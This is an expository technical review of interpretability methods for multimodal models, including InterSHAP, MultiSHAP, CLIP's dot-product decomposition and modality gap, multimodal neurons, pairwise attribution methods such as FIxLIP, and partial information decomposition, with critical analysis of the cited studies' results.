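Wenderoth and colleagues checked InterSHAP on synthetic data in which they controlled where the information was. Each of the 20,000 examples started from two random bits, and the label was their XOR. Random projections turned the bits into noisy vectors of about 100 numbers per modality. There were four versions of the data:

- *One modality suffices:* one modality contains both bits and the other is noise.
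- *Synergy:* each modality contains one bit.
- *Redundancy:* both modalities contain both bits.
- *Random:* neither the inputs nor the labels contain anything to learn.

The researchers trained small early-fusion networks on each version and compared InterSHAP with EMAP, SHAPE and PID. EMAP and SHAPE are measured in F-score points, and PID estimates synergistic information.

| Score | One suffices | Synergy | Redundancy | Random |
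| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InterSHAP (%) | 0.2 | 98.0 | 38.6 | 57.8 |
| EMAP (loss when interactions are removed) | 0 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| SHAPE (gain from interactions) | 16.5 | 27.6 | −47.1 | 15.1 |
| PID | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The first two columns are the best test because their correct values, 0 and 100, are known. InterSHAP comes very close to both. SHAPE gives a gain of 16.5 points where one modality is enough, which Wenderoth and colleagues attribute to its masking and base values. However, they had to reimplement SHAPE from the paper, so their version may be partly responsible.

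They did not know what to expect for redundancy, but the way they built the data suggests an explanation for the 38.6 per cent. A network can average the two noisy copies of the first bit, average the two copies of the second bit, and then compute the XOR of the averages. Writing the bits as +1 and −1 makes XOR a product, up to its sign. The output is then

½(a₁ + b₁) × ½(a₂ + b₂) = ¼(a₁a₂ + a₁b₂ + b₁a₂ + b₁b₂)

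where a₁ and a₂ come from one modality and b₁ and b₂ from the other. Two of the four terms mix the modalities, which gives an interaction share of 50 per cent. A sensible way of using redundant inputs can therefore involve a lot of interaction, even though either input would be enough.

InterSHAP and EMAP differ most clearly on random data, where InterSHAP gives 57.8 per cent and EMAP gives 0.6. EMAP's score is low because the network did no better than guessing on the test data, so removing its interactions could hardly make it worse. InterSHAP instead describes the function the network had learned, and the network was on average 79.8 per cent confident in its answers. Wenderoth and colleagues write that one modality mattered more than the interactions on this data, which can't be right if the interactions make up more than half of the total.

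InterSHAP scores were much lower on a second set of synthetic data, at 15.1 per cent in the version designed for synergy and about 2.5 per cent where one modality was enough. The label was 1 if a sum of numbers from the two modalities exceeded 0.5. An additive score with a threshold solves this task perfectly, so the conversion to probabilities may account for all of the 15.1 per cent.

### How XOR reaches 99.7 per cent

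Wenderoth and colleagues tested the XOR function itself as well as trained networks, and got 99.7 per cent for synergy on XOR. This is surprising at first, because their global score averages the signed effects over the dataset before taking absolute values. If the output is the probability that the answer is 1, XOR's Δ is +0.5 for two of the four input pairs and −0.5 for the other two, so it averages to zero. The single-modality effects are also zero, so synergy's share would be zero divided by zero.

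The paper's appendix gives the solution, although it takes some interpretation. InterSHAP tracks "the highest class probability", which must mean the probability of whichever class the model chose for the complete input. The highest probability for each masked input would always be at least 0.25 with four cell types, but the baseline for B-cell progenitors was 0.007. For XOR, the chosen class's probability is 1 with both modalities and 0.5 otherwise. Δ is then +0.5 for all four pairs, so nothing cancels and the share is 100 per cent. The missing 0.3 percentage points probably come from using a limited number of random replacements.

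Effects can still cancel when a model combines modalities differently for different inputs. Suppose the model needs both modalities for half the posts, so the probability of the chosen class is 1 with both and 0.5 otherwise. For the other half, either modality is enough, so the probability is 1 with one or both and 0.5 with neither. Δ is +0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second, so the global score is zero. The local version, which takes absolute values for each example first, gives 100 per cent for the first half and 33 per cent for the second.

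Wenderoth and colleagues consider the cancellation useful because it prevents inflated scores. It does remove sampling noise. For the XOR function with all the information in one modality, the global score was 0.0 per cent and the local score was 1.8 per cent. But a global score of zero can't establish that interactions are absent, although they claim that InterSHAP can do so conclusively.

### More than two modalities

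InterSHAP also works with three or more modalities, but its percentages become harder to interpret. On the synergy data, its score fell from 98.0 per cent with two modalities to 88.8 with three and 64.1 with four. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute the drop partly to how the label was defined with more than two modalities. It was 1 only if exactly one bit was 1, so two 1s were enough to determine the label. They also point out that the networks learned these tasks less well, and they can't rule out that InterSHAP itself contributed to the drop.

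The measured share of interaction can depend on the number of modalities, even when the whole effect is an interaction. Suppose three modalities contain one bit each, and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. Any one or two bits leave the probability of the correct answer at 0.5, and all three raise it to 1, so the whole effect is an interaction. The Shapley interaction index assigns 0.25 to each of the three pairs, or 0.75 in total, although the probability rises by only 0.5. The formula offsets the excess by assigning about −0.083 to each single modality. Taking absolute values makes these corrections look like effects of the single modalities, so the interaction share is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 75 per cent instead of 100. With four modalities it is 67 per cent. Scores for models with different numbers of modalities are therefore not comparable.

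The computation also grows quickly, because each added modality doubles the number of combinations to evaluate. With two modalities, Swift and colleagues needed only four runs of the network per patient and about three minutes for all 575 patients.

### Survival with a brain tumour

Swift and colleagues tested the common assumption that better multimodal predictions come from learned interactions. Using microscope slides of tumour tissue and measurements of gene activity, they compared four fusion schemes on the same encodings. The C-index is the probability that a model correctly orders two random patients by survival time, and guessing gives 0.5.

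| Fusion scheme | C-index | Interaction share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early fusion (joined encodings) | 0.636 | 4.82 |
| Gated | 0.807 | 4.45 |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 3.03 |
| Bilinear (products of features) | 0.819 | 3.72 |

Interaction made up less than 5 per cent in every model. The slides contributed 37 to 44 per cent and the genes 52 to 60 per cent. The better predictions of the last three models evidently don't come from more interaction.

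Swift and colleagues go further and present an inverse relationship, in which better models have smaller interaction shares. The evidence for this is weak. It comes from four models, three of which perform almost equally well, and the gated model's share does not differ significantly from the baseline's. The rank correlation is −0.80, but one in six random orderings of four models would give a correlation at least that negative. Ten-fold cross-validation of the early-fusion model also gave an interaction share of 1.05 per cent instead of 4.82. With that figure, the weakest model would have the smallest share, and the relationship would disappear.

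The low share for bilinear fusion surprised the researchers, who argue that this design can't suppress its multiplicative terms. But a product contains little interaction if one of its factors barely varies between patients, as is the case for the tensor network's products.

The researchers also suggest that the separately trained encoders may have absorbed interactions before the fusion stage. This isn't possible for interactions between whole modalities, because an encoder that receives only the slide can't compute anything that depends on the genes. A model that is additive in the two encodings is therefore also additive in the slide and the gene measurements. The encoders may instead have discarded details that an interaction depends on. The slide encoder was trained on ImageNet photographs, and the researchers averaged its features over all patches of a slide. So the study is good evidence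 about these models, but not about whether tissue and genes interact in the disease.

Median survival was 33.6 months for patients with above-median interaction shares and 114.0 months for the rest. Swift and colleagues rightly warn against using the share as a medical marker. It is calculated from the model's own predictions, which are meant to correlate with survival. They also found that the share correlated only weakly (0.12) with the cross-attention model's attention weights.

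### An inconsistency in the glioma formula

The formula printed in the glioma study differs from InterSHAP's definition. The study's formula divides half of Δ by the sum of that half and the two full Shapley values. The numerator therefore includes only half of the interaction, and the denominator counts that half again, because the Shapley values already include the interaction.

The paper's worked example has log-risk scores of 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with the slide, 0.6 with the genes and 1.05 with both, so Δ is 0.05. InterSHAP's definition gives 0.05 / (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.05), or 4.8 per cent, but the paper reports 2.4 per cent. An arithmetic error also makes the Shapley value for the genes 0.6 instead of 0.625. With the correct value, the three terms add up to 1.075, not the full prediction of 1.05.

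It is unclear which formula produced the results. The printed formula gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 33 per cent, for XOR, but Swift and colleagues report 99.7 per cent in their test on synthetic XOR data, which suggests their software used the original definition. If the printed formula did produce the table above, the true shares would be roughly twice as large, and the models would still be mostly additive.

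### Humour, hospital records and training for synergy

Other studies have also found low interaction shares. Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, used InterSHAP to check whether an extra training objective increases interaction. The share rose from 5.78 to 7.32 per cent on UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection dataset, and from 1.34 to 2.54 per cent on MIMIC hospital records. Both increases were statistically significant over 15 random starts.

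A joke often depends on how someone delivers the words, so the low figure for humour may mean that the model, which was right only 65.4 per cent of the time, failed to learn the interactions that the task requires. The scores also varied a lot between random starts, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on UR-FUNNY, so comparing two single networks could easily mislead. Wen and colleagues considered the estimates on test sets of 686 and 138 examples too noisy to compare methods.

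Wenderoth and colleagues had measured somewhat higher shares on hospital records, from 1.2 to 6.8 per cent for a group of diagnoses and from 11.0 to 12.3 per cent for time of death. The time-of-death result is little evidence about medicine, because the models did only slightly better than always choosing the most common of the six periods into which they sorted patients. Their average F-score was about 15.5 per cent, compared with about 14 for that fixed choice.

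Training methods that aim for synergy have produced the highest shares on real data. The method in *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) raised the share from 5.22 to 10.31 per cent for emotion recognition and from 12.10 to 18.21 per cent for action recognition in videos. The paper's standard design combines the outputs of separate encoders in a single linear layer. If that layer produces the class scores directly, the model is additive until the scores are converted into probabilities, so the whole share comes from that conversion. In that case, a higher share might reflect only a change in the model's confidence.

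As a second kind of evidence, Chen and colleagues report the share of cases that the joint model gets right when every single-modality predictor is wrong. For emotions, with one type of encoder, this share rose from 10.13 to 18.35 per cent. An additive model can also get such cases right. If the video predictor gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the sound predictor gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, neither chooses B, but averaging the two gives B the highest probability.

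### A score for every patch and word

InterSHAP treats a whole photo as one player, so it can't show which parts interact. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) instead treats every image patch and every word as a player. FIxLIP applies a related idea to paired image and text encoders.

For a photo with 49 patches and a question with 8 words, MultiSHAP produces a table of 392 numbers. To compute the entry for one patch and one word, it does the following:

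1. Choose a random set of other patches and words to keep, and hide the rest. Hidden patches become zeros, and a placeholder replaces hidden words.
2. Run the model with the chosen patch and word both present, with only one of them, and with neither.
3. Calculate Δ from the four outputs.
4. Repeat with other random sets and average the results.

A positive entry means that the patch and the word contribute more together than separately, and a negative entry means that they contribute less. Wang and Wang call these synergy and suppression. Each column can be shown as a heatmap for one word. With 128 random sets, processing one example took 70 seconds on a laptop.

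How the sets are sampled affects what the average measures. The Shapley index gives equal weight to sets of every size, from nearly empty to nearly complete. The algorithm printed in the paper draws sets uniformly at random, so almost all of them contain about half of the parts. The text also mentions a scheme that balances the sizes, which would bring the estimate closer to the Shapley index.

Wang and Wang summarise each table by its synergy ratio, the share of total strength that comes from positive entries. In one example, with a ratio of 0.41, the model correctly answers "no" to "Are both dogs white?" They attribute this to suppression filtering out misleading evidence from the white dog. In another, with a ratio of 0.62, the model gives the wrong colour for the top of a bottle. They attribute this to harmful synergy with colourful objects nearby. Since synergy and suppression can each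 be helpful or harmful, such explanations fit any outcome.

The paper describes the score it analyses as the one for the predicted answer, but its definition uses the correct answer. These scores differ when the model is wrong, so a positive entry could support either the model's mistake or the correct answer, and the reader can't tell which the bottle heatmap shows.

The average ratios over 500 examples are close to 0.5, the value that random noise around zero would give. They are 0.515 for general questions about photos, 0.517 for diagnosing rare diseases from faces, and 0.537 and 0.558 for matching captions to photos. The ratio was higher for a syndrome with very distinctive facial features (0.613) than for one with less distinctive features (0.543), and a third syndrome fell between them. This order matches clinical expectations, but three groups would fall into it by chance one time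 in six. Wang and Wang did not test the method on data with planted interactions, which could have shown how much of the table is noise.

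## Image and text encoders joined by a dot product, 2021 to 2026

InterSHAP and MultiSHAP estimate interactions by running a model repeatedly with parts of the input missing, because most networks have no simple formula for how they combine their inputs. A dual encoder does have one, since it encodes image and text separately and then compares the two vectors with a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Although fusion happens only in this last step, the score is not additive. The best-known dual encoder is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021.

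### How CLIP learns

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and works as follows:

1. The image encoder turns every image into a vector u, the text encoder turns every text into a vector v, and the software scales all vectors to length 1.
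2. The dot product of every image with every text gives an N by N table. For vectors of length 1, this is the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. The software divides the table by a number τ, called the temperature, and a softmax turns each image's row into probabilities that the texts belong to it. A second softmax does the same for each text's column.
4. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the probabilities of the real pairs.

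For image i, the loss is

−log [exp(u_i · v_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i · v_j / τ)]

The temperature is also learned, and in the finished model it is 1/100, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the probabilities. If one caption's cosine similarity is 0.03 higher than another's, its probability is about 20 times as high (e³).

CLIP's batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each batch's table of image-text scores had over a billion entries, nearly all for mismatched pairs. EMAP relies on a model's scores for mismatched pairs, which is a weakness when the model never trained on them. Most models never do, but CLIP does. EMAP's table also takes little compute for a dual encoder, since N images and N texts need 2N encoder runs, while a joint model needs N² runs.

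To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way, without any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train that network.

### Splitting the dot product

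Let ū and v̄ be the average image vector and the average text vector over a dataset. Writing u as ū + (u − ū) and v as v̄ + (v − v̄), then multiplying out, gives

u · v = (u − ū) · (v − v̄) + u · v̄ + ū · v − ū · v̄

The term u · v̄ depends only on the image, ū · v depends only on the text, and ū · v̄ is a constant, so these three terms form the additive part. The remaining term is the interaction. This is exactly EMAP's split, because u · v̄ is the image's average score over all texts and ū · v is the text's average score over all images.

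For example, say a photo of a flood has the vector (1, 0) and a photo of a dog has (0.6, 0.8). The caption "flood" has (0.8, 0.6) and the caption "dog" has (0, 1). The averages are (0.8, 0.4) for the photos and (0.4, 0.8) for the captions. Subtracting these averages from the vectors for the flood photo and its caption gives an interaction of (0.2, −0.4) · (0.4, −0.2) = 0.16.

| Photo | Caption | Score | Additive part | Interaction |
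| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood | "flood" | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Flood | "dog" | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Dog | "flood" | 0.96 | 1.12 | −0.16 |
| Dog | "dog" | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The interaction favours the right caption for both photos. But the dog photo still scores higher with "flood" because that caption scores highly with photos in general.

An additive model would rank the captions in the same order for every photo, since a photo's own term adds the same amount to each caption's score. CLIP therefore needs the interaction between image and text to give different photos different labels, unlike the social-media classifiers that lost almost no performance under EMAP.

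### The modality gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022; not the *MultiViz* team) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy two completely separate regions, although training might be expected to place a photo and its caption at nearly the same point. They called this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the two averages, ū and v̄. For 5,000 captioned photos, the distance was 0.82 out of a possible 2.

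Their explanation starts with the untrained network, which maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so any two images have nearly the same vector. In a randomly initialised ResNet, the average cosine similarity between images was 0.99. When the team initialised one network 25 times and gave it the same data each time, they got 25 separate cones. Two encoders' vectors therefore start out in different regions, even if both encoders receive the same kind of data.

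Training then fails to close the gap. Shifting CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other increased the loss, and the original distance of 0.82 had the lowest loss of all the distances tested. This effect disappeared at higher temperatures, and fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 1/10 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap. In a simulation with six image-text pairs on a sphere, closing the gap increased the loss only when some images lay closer to another image's text than to their own.

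To compare the two causes, they trained two models from scratch on the COCO dataset. The first started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. Before training the second, they rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which cut the starting gap to 0.04, but the gap grew to 0.75 during training. They concluded that initialisation and training both contribute. The second model seems to be the stronger evidence because it shows that training can create most of a CLIP-sized gap from almost nothing.

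Later researchers have disputed what causes the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without the proposed causes and still found a gap after training, so it attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and calls it the "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other causes that studies have proposed, including too little training and an imbalance of information in the training data, but criticizes most of these studies for testing their hypotheses on small numbers of pairs. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), no mechanistic account yet explains how the gap emerges.

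### What closing the gap changes

Changing the gap by shifting the means changes only the additive part of the score. Adding a fixed vector a to every image vector u and a fixed vector b to every text vector v shifts the averages ū and v̄ by the same amounts, so the differences u − ū and v − v̄ stay the same, and so does the interaction. The score gains u · b + a · v + a · b, and none of these terms depends on both inputs.

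It can still change the answer. In the example, the gap between the averages is 0.57. Moving both averages to (0.6, 0.6) closes the gap, and the dog photo then scores 0.88 with "dog" and 0.80 with "flood". The photo now gets the right label, although all four interaction values are unchanged.

Shifting every image vector by a changes the score of each caption v by a fixed amount, a · v, whatever the photo. At CLIP's temperature, adding 0.01 to a caption's score multiplies its odds by 2.7. But if a is at right angles to the differences between the caption vectors, every score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The effect of the gap therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

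Liang and colleagues tried shifts of different sizes on five classification tasks. The gap that gave the highest accuracy was larger than the original for some tasks and smaller for others. Accuracy rose from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent on EuroSAT (satellite images), but only from 53.89 to 53.96 per cent on SVHN (house numbers). Since they report the best of many shifts, the smallest gains may be due to chance.

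They also measured how often CLIP gave photos of faces an offensive label, such as "thief" or the name of an animal. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the rate for all seven racial groups, for example from 15.7 to 13.7 per cent for white people. The shift may have lowered the score of the word "thief" for every photo without weakening CLIP's association between faces and crime.

The derivation doesn't apply exactly to these experiments, because the researchers rescaled the shifted vectors to length 1. Rescaling also changes the interaction, which in the two-photo example rises from 0.16 to 0.21.

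More recent results support the view that the gap is a poor guide to performance. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) finds that the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, while zero-shot performance follows a different pattern. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single consequence or remedy that holds for every task.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and written words

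The split measures the size of the interaction but doesn't show what the vectors represent. Their individual entries are hard to interpret because rotating all image and text vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so training does little to align concepts with single entries. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined neurons slightly earlier in the network, in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder.

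"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (2021) describes neurons that respond to a concept in several forms. One responds to photos of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or drawn, and to an image of the word "spider". The paper compares this neuron to one in the human brain that responds to photos and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

To interpret a neuron, they generated images that activate it strongly, collected the dataset images that activate it most, and tested it with pictures of English words. They judged 76 per cent of the 50 neurons they checked to be interpretable. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, and they could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. With only 50 neurons, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64 to 88 per cent.

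The images that activate a neuron most can mislead about what it does at ordinary levels of activation. The team therefore collected about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent were related to Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, so it seems to represent a cluster of associations rather than one person.

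The researchers then tried to mislead the model by printing a word or string of symbols eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photos. They counted how often the predicted label changed to the target. "Trash" changed the label to "waste container" for 95.4 per cent of the photos, "shark" changed it to "great white shark" for 62.2 per cent, and "$$$" changed it to "piggy bank" for 36.4 per cent. The researchers had chosen "$$$" because a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to that string.

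These attacks show that writing in a photo can determine the label, but not that a particular neuron is responsible, since a printed word affects many neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a less prominent but more direct check. For several emotion words, the researchers took the image neuron that seemed to contribute most, raised its activation on a blank image, and confirmed that the word's score increased.

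The name "multimodal neuron" is slightly misleading. These neurons belong to the image encoder, which receives only pixels, so the caption can't affect them. They are evidence of a cross-modal correlation that CLIP learned by matching images with text. The image and a given caption interact only through the dot product.

OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP often recognises photos taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no neuron for the city. They suspected that the information lies in a direction across many neurons, the kind of structure sparse autoencoders are meant to find.

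*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found similar neurons in a transformer trained only on text before it received images. Changing these neurons' activity removed concepts from the transformer's captions.

### Why two heatmaps are not enough

Suppose a photo of a dog and a cat has the caption "a dog and a cat". One model gets 1 point of similarity from the dog's region paired with "dog" and 1 point from the cat's region with "cat". A second model also gets 2 points, but from the wrong pairs, the dog's region with "cat" and the cat's region with "dog".

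A heatmap over the photo shows each region's total points across all the words, and a highlighted caption shows each word's total points across all the regions. Every total is 1 for both models, so their heatmaps are identical. The totals don't show which word matched which region.

A user could instead make a heatmap for each word by giving CLIP the caption "dog" and then the caption "cat". This often helps, but the text encoder may represent a word differently on its own than in a sentence. To explain the original score, a method needs a table with an entry for every word-region pair.

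### Attributing the score to pairs

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, compute such a table from gradients. They start from the four-term difference used for interactions elsewhere, with a black image and a row of padding tokens as the baseline. Because the score is a dot product, the difference simplifies to

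(u − u₀) · (v − v₀)

where u₀ and v₀ are the vectors of the black image and the padding. This is the interaction term from the split, with baseline vectors in place of the dataset averages.

The method next divides u − u₀ among the image patches. It moves from the black image to the real one in 50 small steps and measures at each step how every patch affects the output vector. It then averages each patch's effects and multiplies the average by how much the patch changed, which gives the patch's share of u − u₀ as a vector. The words get shares of v − v₀ in the same way. The entry for a patch and a word is the dot product of their shares. If the patch of flood water contributes (0.3, −0.1) and the word "flood" contributes (0.4, 0.2), the entry is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10.

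The entries add up to the four-term difference, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. They add up to the whole score only if the baselines have almost no similarity to anything, which Moeller and colleagues assume. If that assumption fails, the missing terms each depend on at most one modality, so the table still divides the interaction correctly. The derivation requires that neither encoder depends on the other's input, so it doesn't extend to transformers with cross-attention.

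To test the tables, the researchers deleted the patches with the highest entries and measured how quickly the similarity fell. For OpenAI's model on COCO, the area under the resulting curve was 16.3 with their method and 20.5 with random deletion, where lower is better. Four rival methods scored between 20.3 and 24.0, ranging from slightly better than random deletion to worse.

They also checked whether the patch with the highest entry for an object's name lay inside the box people had drawn around the object. It did in 79.0 per cent of cases, compared with 54.6 per cent for the best rival method. A CLIP model trained on the LAION dataset reached only 63.3 per cent, which rose to 83.2 per cent after fine-tuning on COCO captions. These figures depend on both the method and the model. If CLIP matches "snowboard" with the snow, an accurate table would have its highest entry at a patch of snow,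 which the test would count as wrong.

The fine-tuning result is easier to interpret because only the model changed. A test with photos of two different objects is also easier to interpret. An object's name had a positive total with its own region in 97.1 per cent of cases, and a negative total with the other object's region in 65.6 per cent. A mismatch therefore often lowers CLIP's score for the pair, at least relative to a black image. The wrong region did not lower the score in about a third of cases, and roughly half of the clear failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields.

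For speed, the researchers computed the entries for the second-to-last layer of each encoder rather than for the pixels and words. This makes the maps harder to interpret, because attention has already mixed information between positions by that layer, so the vector at a patch may describe something elsewhere in the photo. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) has since used the same method to predict which parts of a picture people look at.

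### FIxLIP and the weighted Banzhaf index

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, presented a method called FIxLIP at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It hides parts of the input instead of using gradients, and fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ e₀ + Σ e_i + Σ e_ij

The first sum runs over the patches and words that remain visible, and the second runs over all pairs of these, including pairs within one modality. The fit minimises the squared error over many random selections, in which each patch or word stays visible with probability p.

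The resulting pair values are weighted Banzhaf interactions, a relative of the Shapley interaction index. The value for a patch and a word is the average of their four-term difference over random selections of the other parts. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) linked this average to the best-fitting formula. With p = 0.5, every selection is equally likely, as in the algorithm printed in *MultiSHAP*. A higher p keeps more of the photo and caption visible, so the inputs look more like those the model was trained on.

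The result depends on p, much as it depends on the baseline. Suppose three parts raise the score by 1 only when all three are visible. Any two of them interact only if the third is visible, so their interaction value is p, which was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in the settings the researchers tested. Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values don't have to add up to the full score.

Baniecki and colleagues use them mainly because p controls how much of the input stays visible. The choice also makes the computation faster. Each part stays visible independently, so the method can draw image and text masks separately, encode each masked image and each masked text once, and compute the dot product of every image-text pair. About 1,450 masked images and as many masked texts give the 2.1 million scores used in the main experiments. This shortcut made the model runs over 20 times faster and the whole explanation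 about 5 times faster. It is not known whether Shapley weights can also be separated by modality.

In the clearest test, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photos into one image and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects. An explanation scores well if it gives each object's word positive values with that object's patches and negative values with all other patches. The score is the share of the values' total strength that has the right sign. FIxLIP's row uses p = 0.7, and GAME is the attention method of Chefer and colleagues.

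| Method | Type | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAME | Heatmaps | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Heatmaps | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | Heatmaps | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | Pairs | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP | Pairs | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The heatmaps get worse with each added object, as the dog and cat example would suggest. The paper gives 0.25 as the random baseline, but that is the score for a table of equal positive values. Under the printed formula, random values around zero would score 0.5. Both pair methods also score well above 0.5.

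Baniecki and colleagues argue that FIxLIP is more faithful than the gradient method because it includes the effects of single parts and of pairs within a modality. In two further tests, FIxLIP was much better at predicting how the similarity changes when parts are hidden, but it had an advantage because both tests hide parts the same way FIxLIP does when fitting its formula. In the four-photo test, the gradient method does better whenever the caption names two or more objects. The gradient method is probably the better choice for finding which word matched which region, while FIxLIP is better for predicting the effect of removing something.

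FIxLIP becomes less accurate as the number of parts grows. A CLIP model with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, so the researchers suggest keeping, for example, the 72 parts with the largest individual effects and fitting only their 2,556 pairs. This could discard a part that matters only in combination with others, as each input does in XOR.

In one example, FIxLIP found that the strongest link was between the text token "doll" and a patch of the photo containing the word "dollar". The similarity score seemed reasonable, but it came partly from matching spelling. A heatmap could have highlighted both the token and the patch without showing that CLIP had connected them.

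A table of pairs still misses effects that depend on three or more parts together. For a photo of a black dog and a white cat, whether the caption "a white dog" fits depends on "white", "dog" and an image region together. FIxLIP has to divide that joint effect among pairs and single parts, and Baniecki and colleagues leave higher-order interactions to future work.

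## Measuring redundancy and synergy in bits, 2023 to 2026

A table of word-patch pairs divides up a model's score for one input, but it doesn't show whether the caption and the photo carried the same information about the answer. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information the modalities carry about the answer into redundancy, a unique part for each modality, and synergy, and measures each part in bits. I2MoE's designers named its experts after these kinds of information.

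### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an answer Y is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely. In the AND task, the answer is 1 for only one input pair in four, so the entropy is lower, at 0.811 bits.

Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. In AND, a caption of 0 means the answer is 0, while a caption of 1 leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the caption carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the answer. The photo also carries 0.311 bits, and the two together carry all 0.811 bits.

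### Three equations for four unknowns

With R for redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for the unique parts and S for synergy, PID requires that

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂
I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The three quantities on the left can be calculated from the data, but there are four unknowns on the right. For AND, the equations allow any redundancy R from 0 to 0.311 bits. If R is 0, each modality has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.189 bits. If R is 0.311, neither modality has any unique information and the synergy is 0.5 bits. Choosing between these solutions requires a fourth assumption.

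If no part can be negative, some cases can be solved without further assumptions. In XOR, neither modality alone carries any information about the answer, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all 0 and the full 1 bit is synergy. If both modalities are copies of a 1-bit answer, each carries 1 bit alone and they carry 1 bit together. Redundancy below 1 bit would make the synergy negative, so the redundancy is exactly 1 bit.

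### Rearranging the data

In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adopted a fourth assumption, which Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed in 2014. Under this assumption, redundancy and unique information depend only on how each modality by itself relates to the answer, and only synergy depends on which captions occur with which photos.

The definition therefore considers every imaginary dataset q in which the caption has the same relation to the answer as in the real data p, and so does the photo, but the captions and photos may be paired differently. Among these it picks the one where caption and photo together carry the least information. Synergy is what the real pairing adds:

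S = I_p(X₁, X₂; Y) − min_q I_q(X₁, X₂; Y)

For AND, the minimum can be found by hand:

| Caption | Photo | Answer | Share of real data | Share after rearranging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |

A caption of 0 still occurs with the answer 0 in half of all cases, and a caption of 1 still occurs equally often with each answer. The same holds for the photo. But the caption and photo are now always equal, so the photo adds nothing to the caption, and together they carry 0.311 bits about the answer. This is the minimum, because the caption alone carries that much. The synergy is therefore 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits, and the three equations give 0.311 bits of redundancy and no unique information.

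An interaction score such as InterSHAP gives the AND function a single value, either 33 or 100 per cent depending on the baseline, and has no separate term for redundancy.

Synergy in this sense can also arise when the inputs combine additively. An additive score with a threshold gets every AND answer right, although more than half of the information is synergy. The same is true of the two flood detectors from the first section. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, each carries 0.278 bits and together they carry 0.461. Both relate to the answer in the same way, so the definition counts 0.278 bits as redundancy and the remaining 0.18 as synergy. Yet the best way to combine them is to add their log odds, so some synergy is just the benefit of having a second source of evidence.

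### Two estimators

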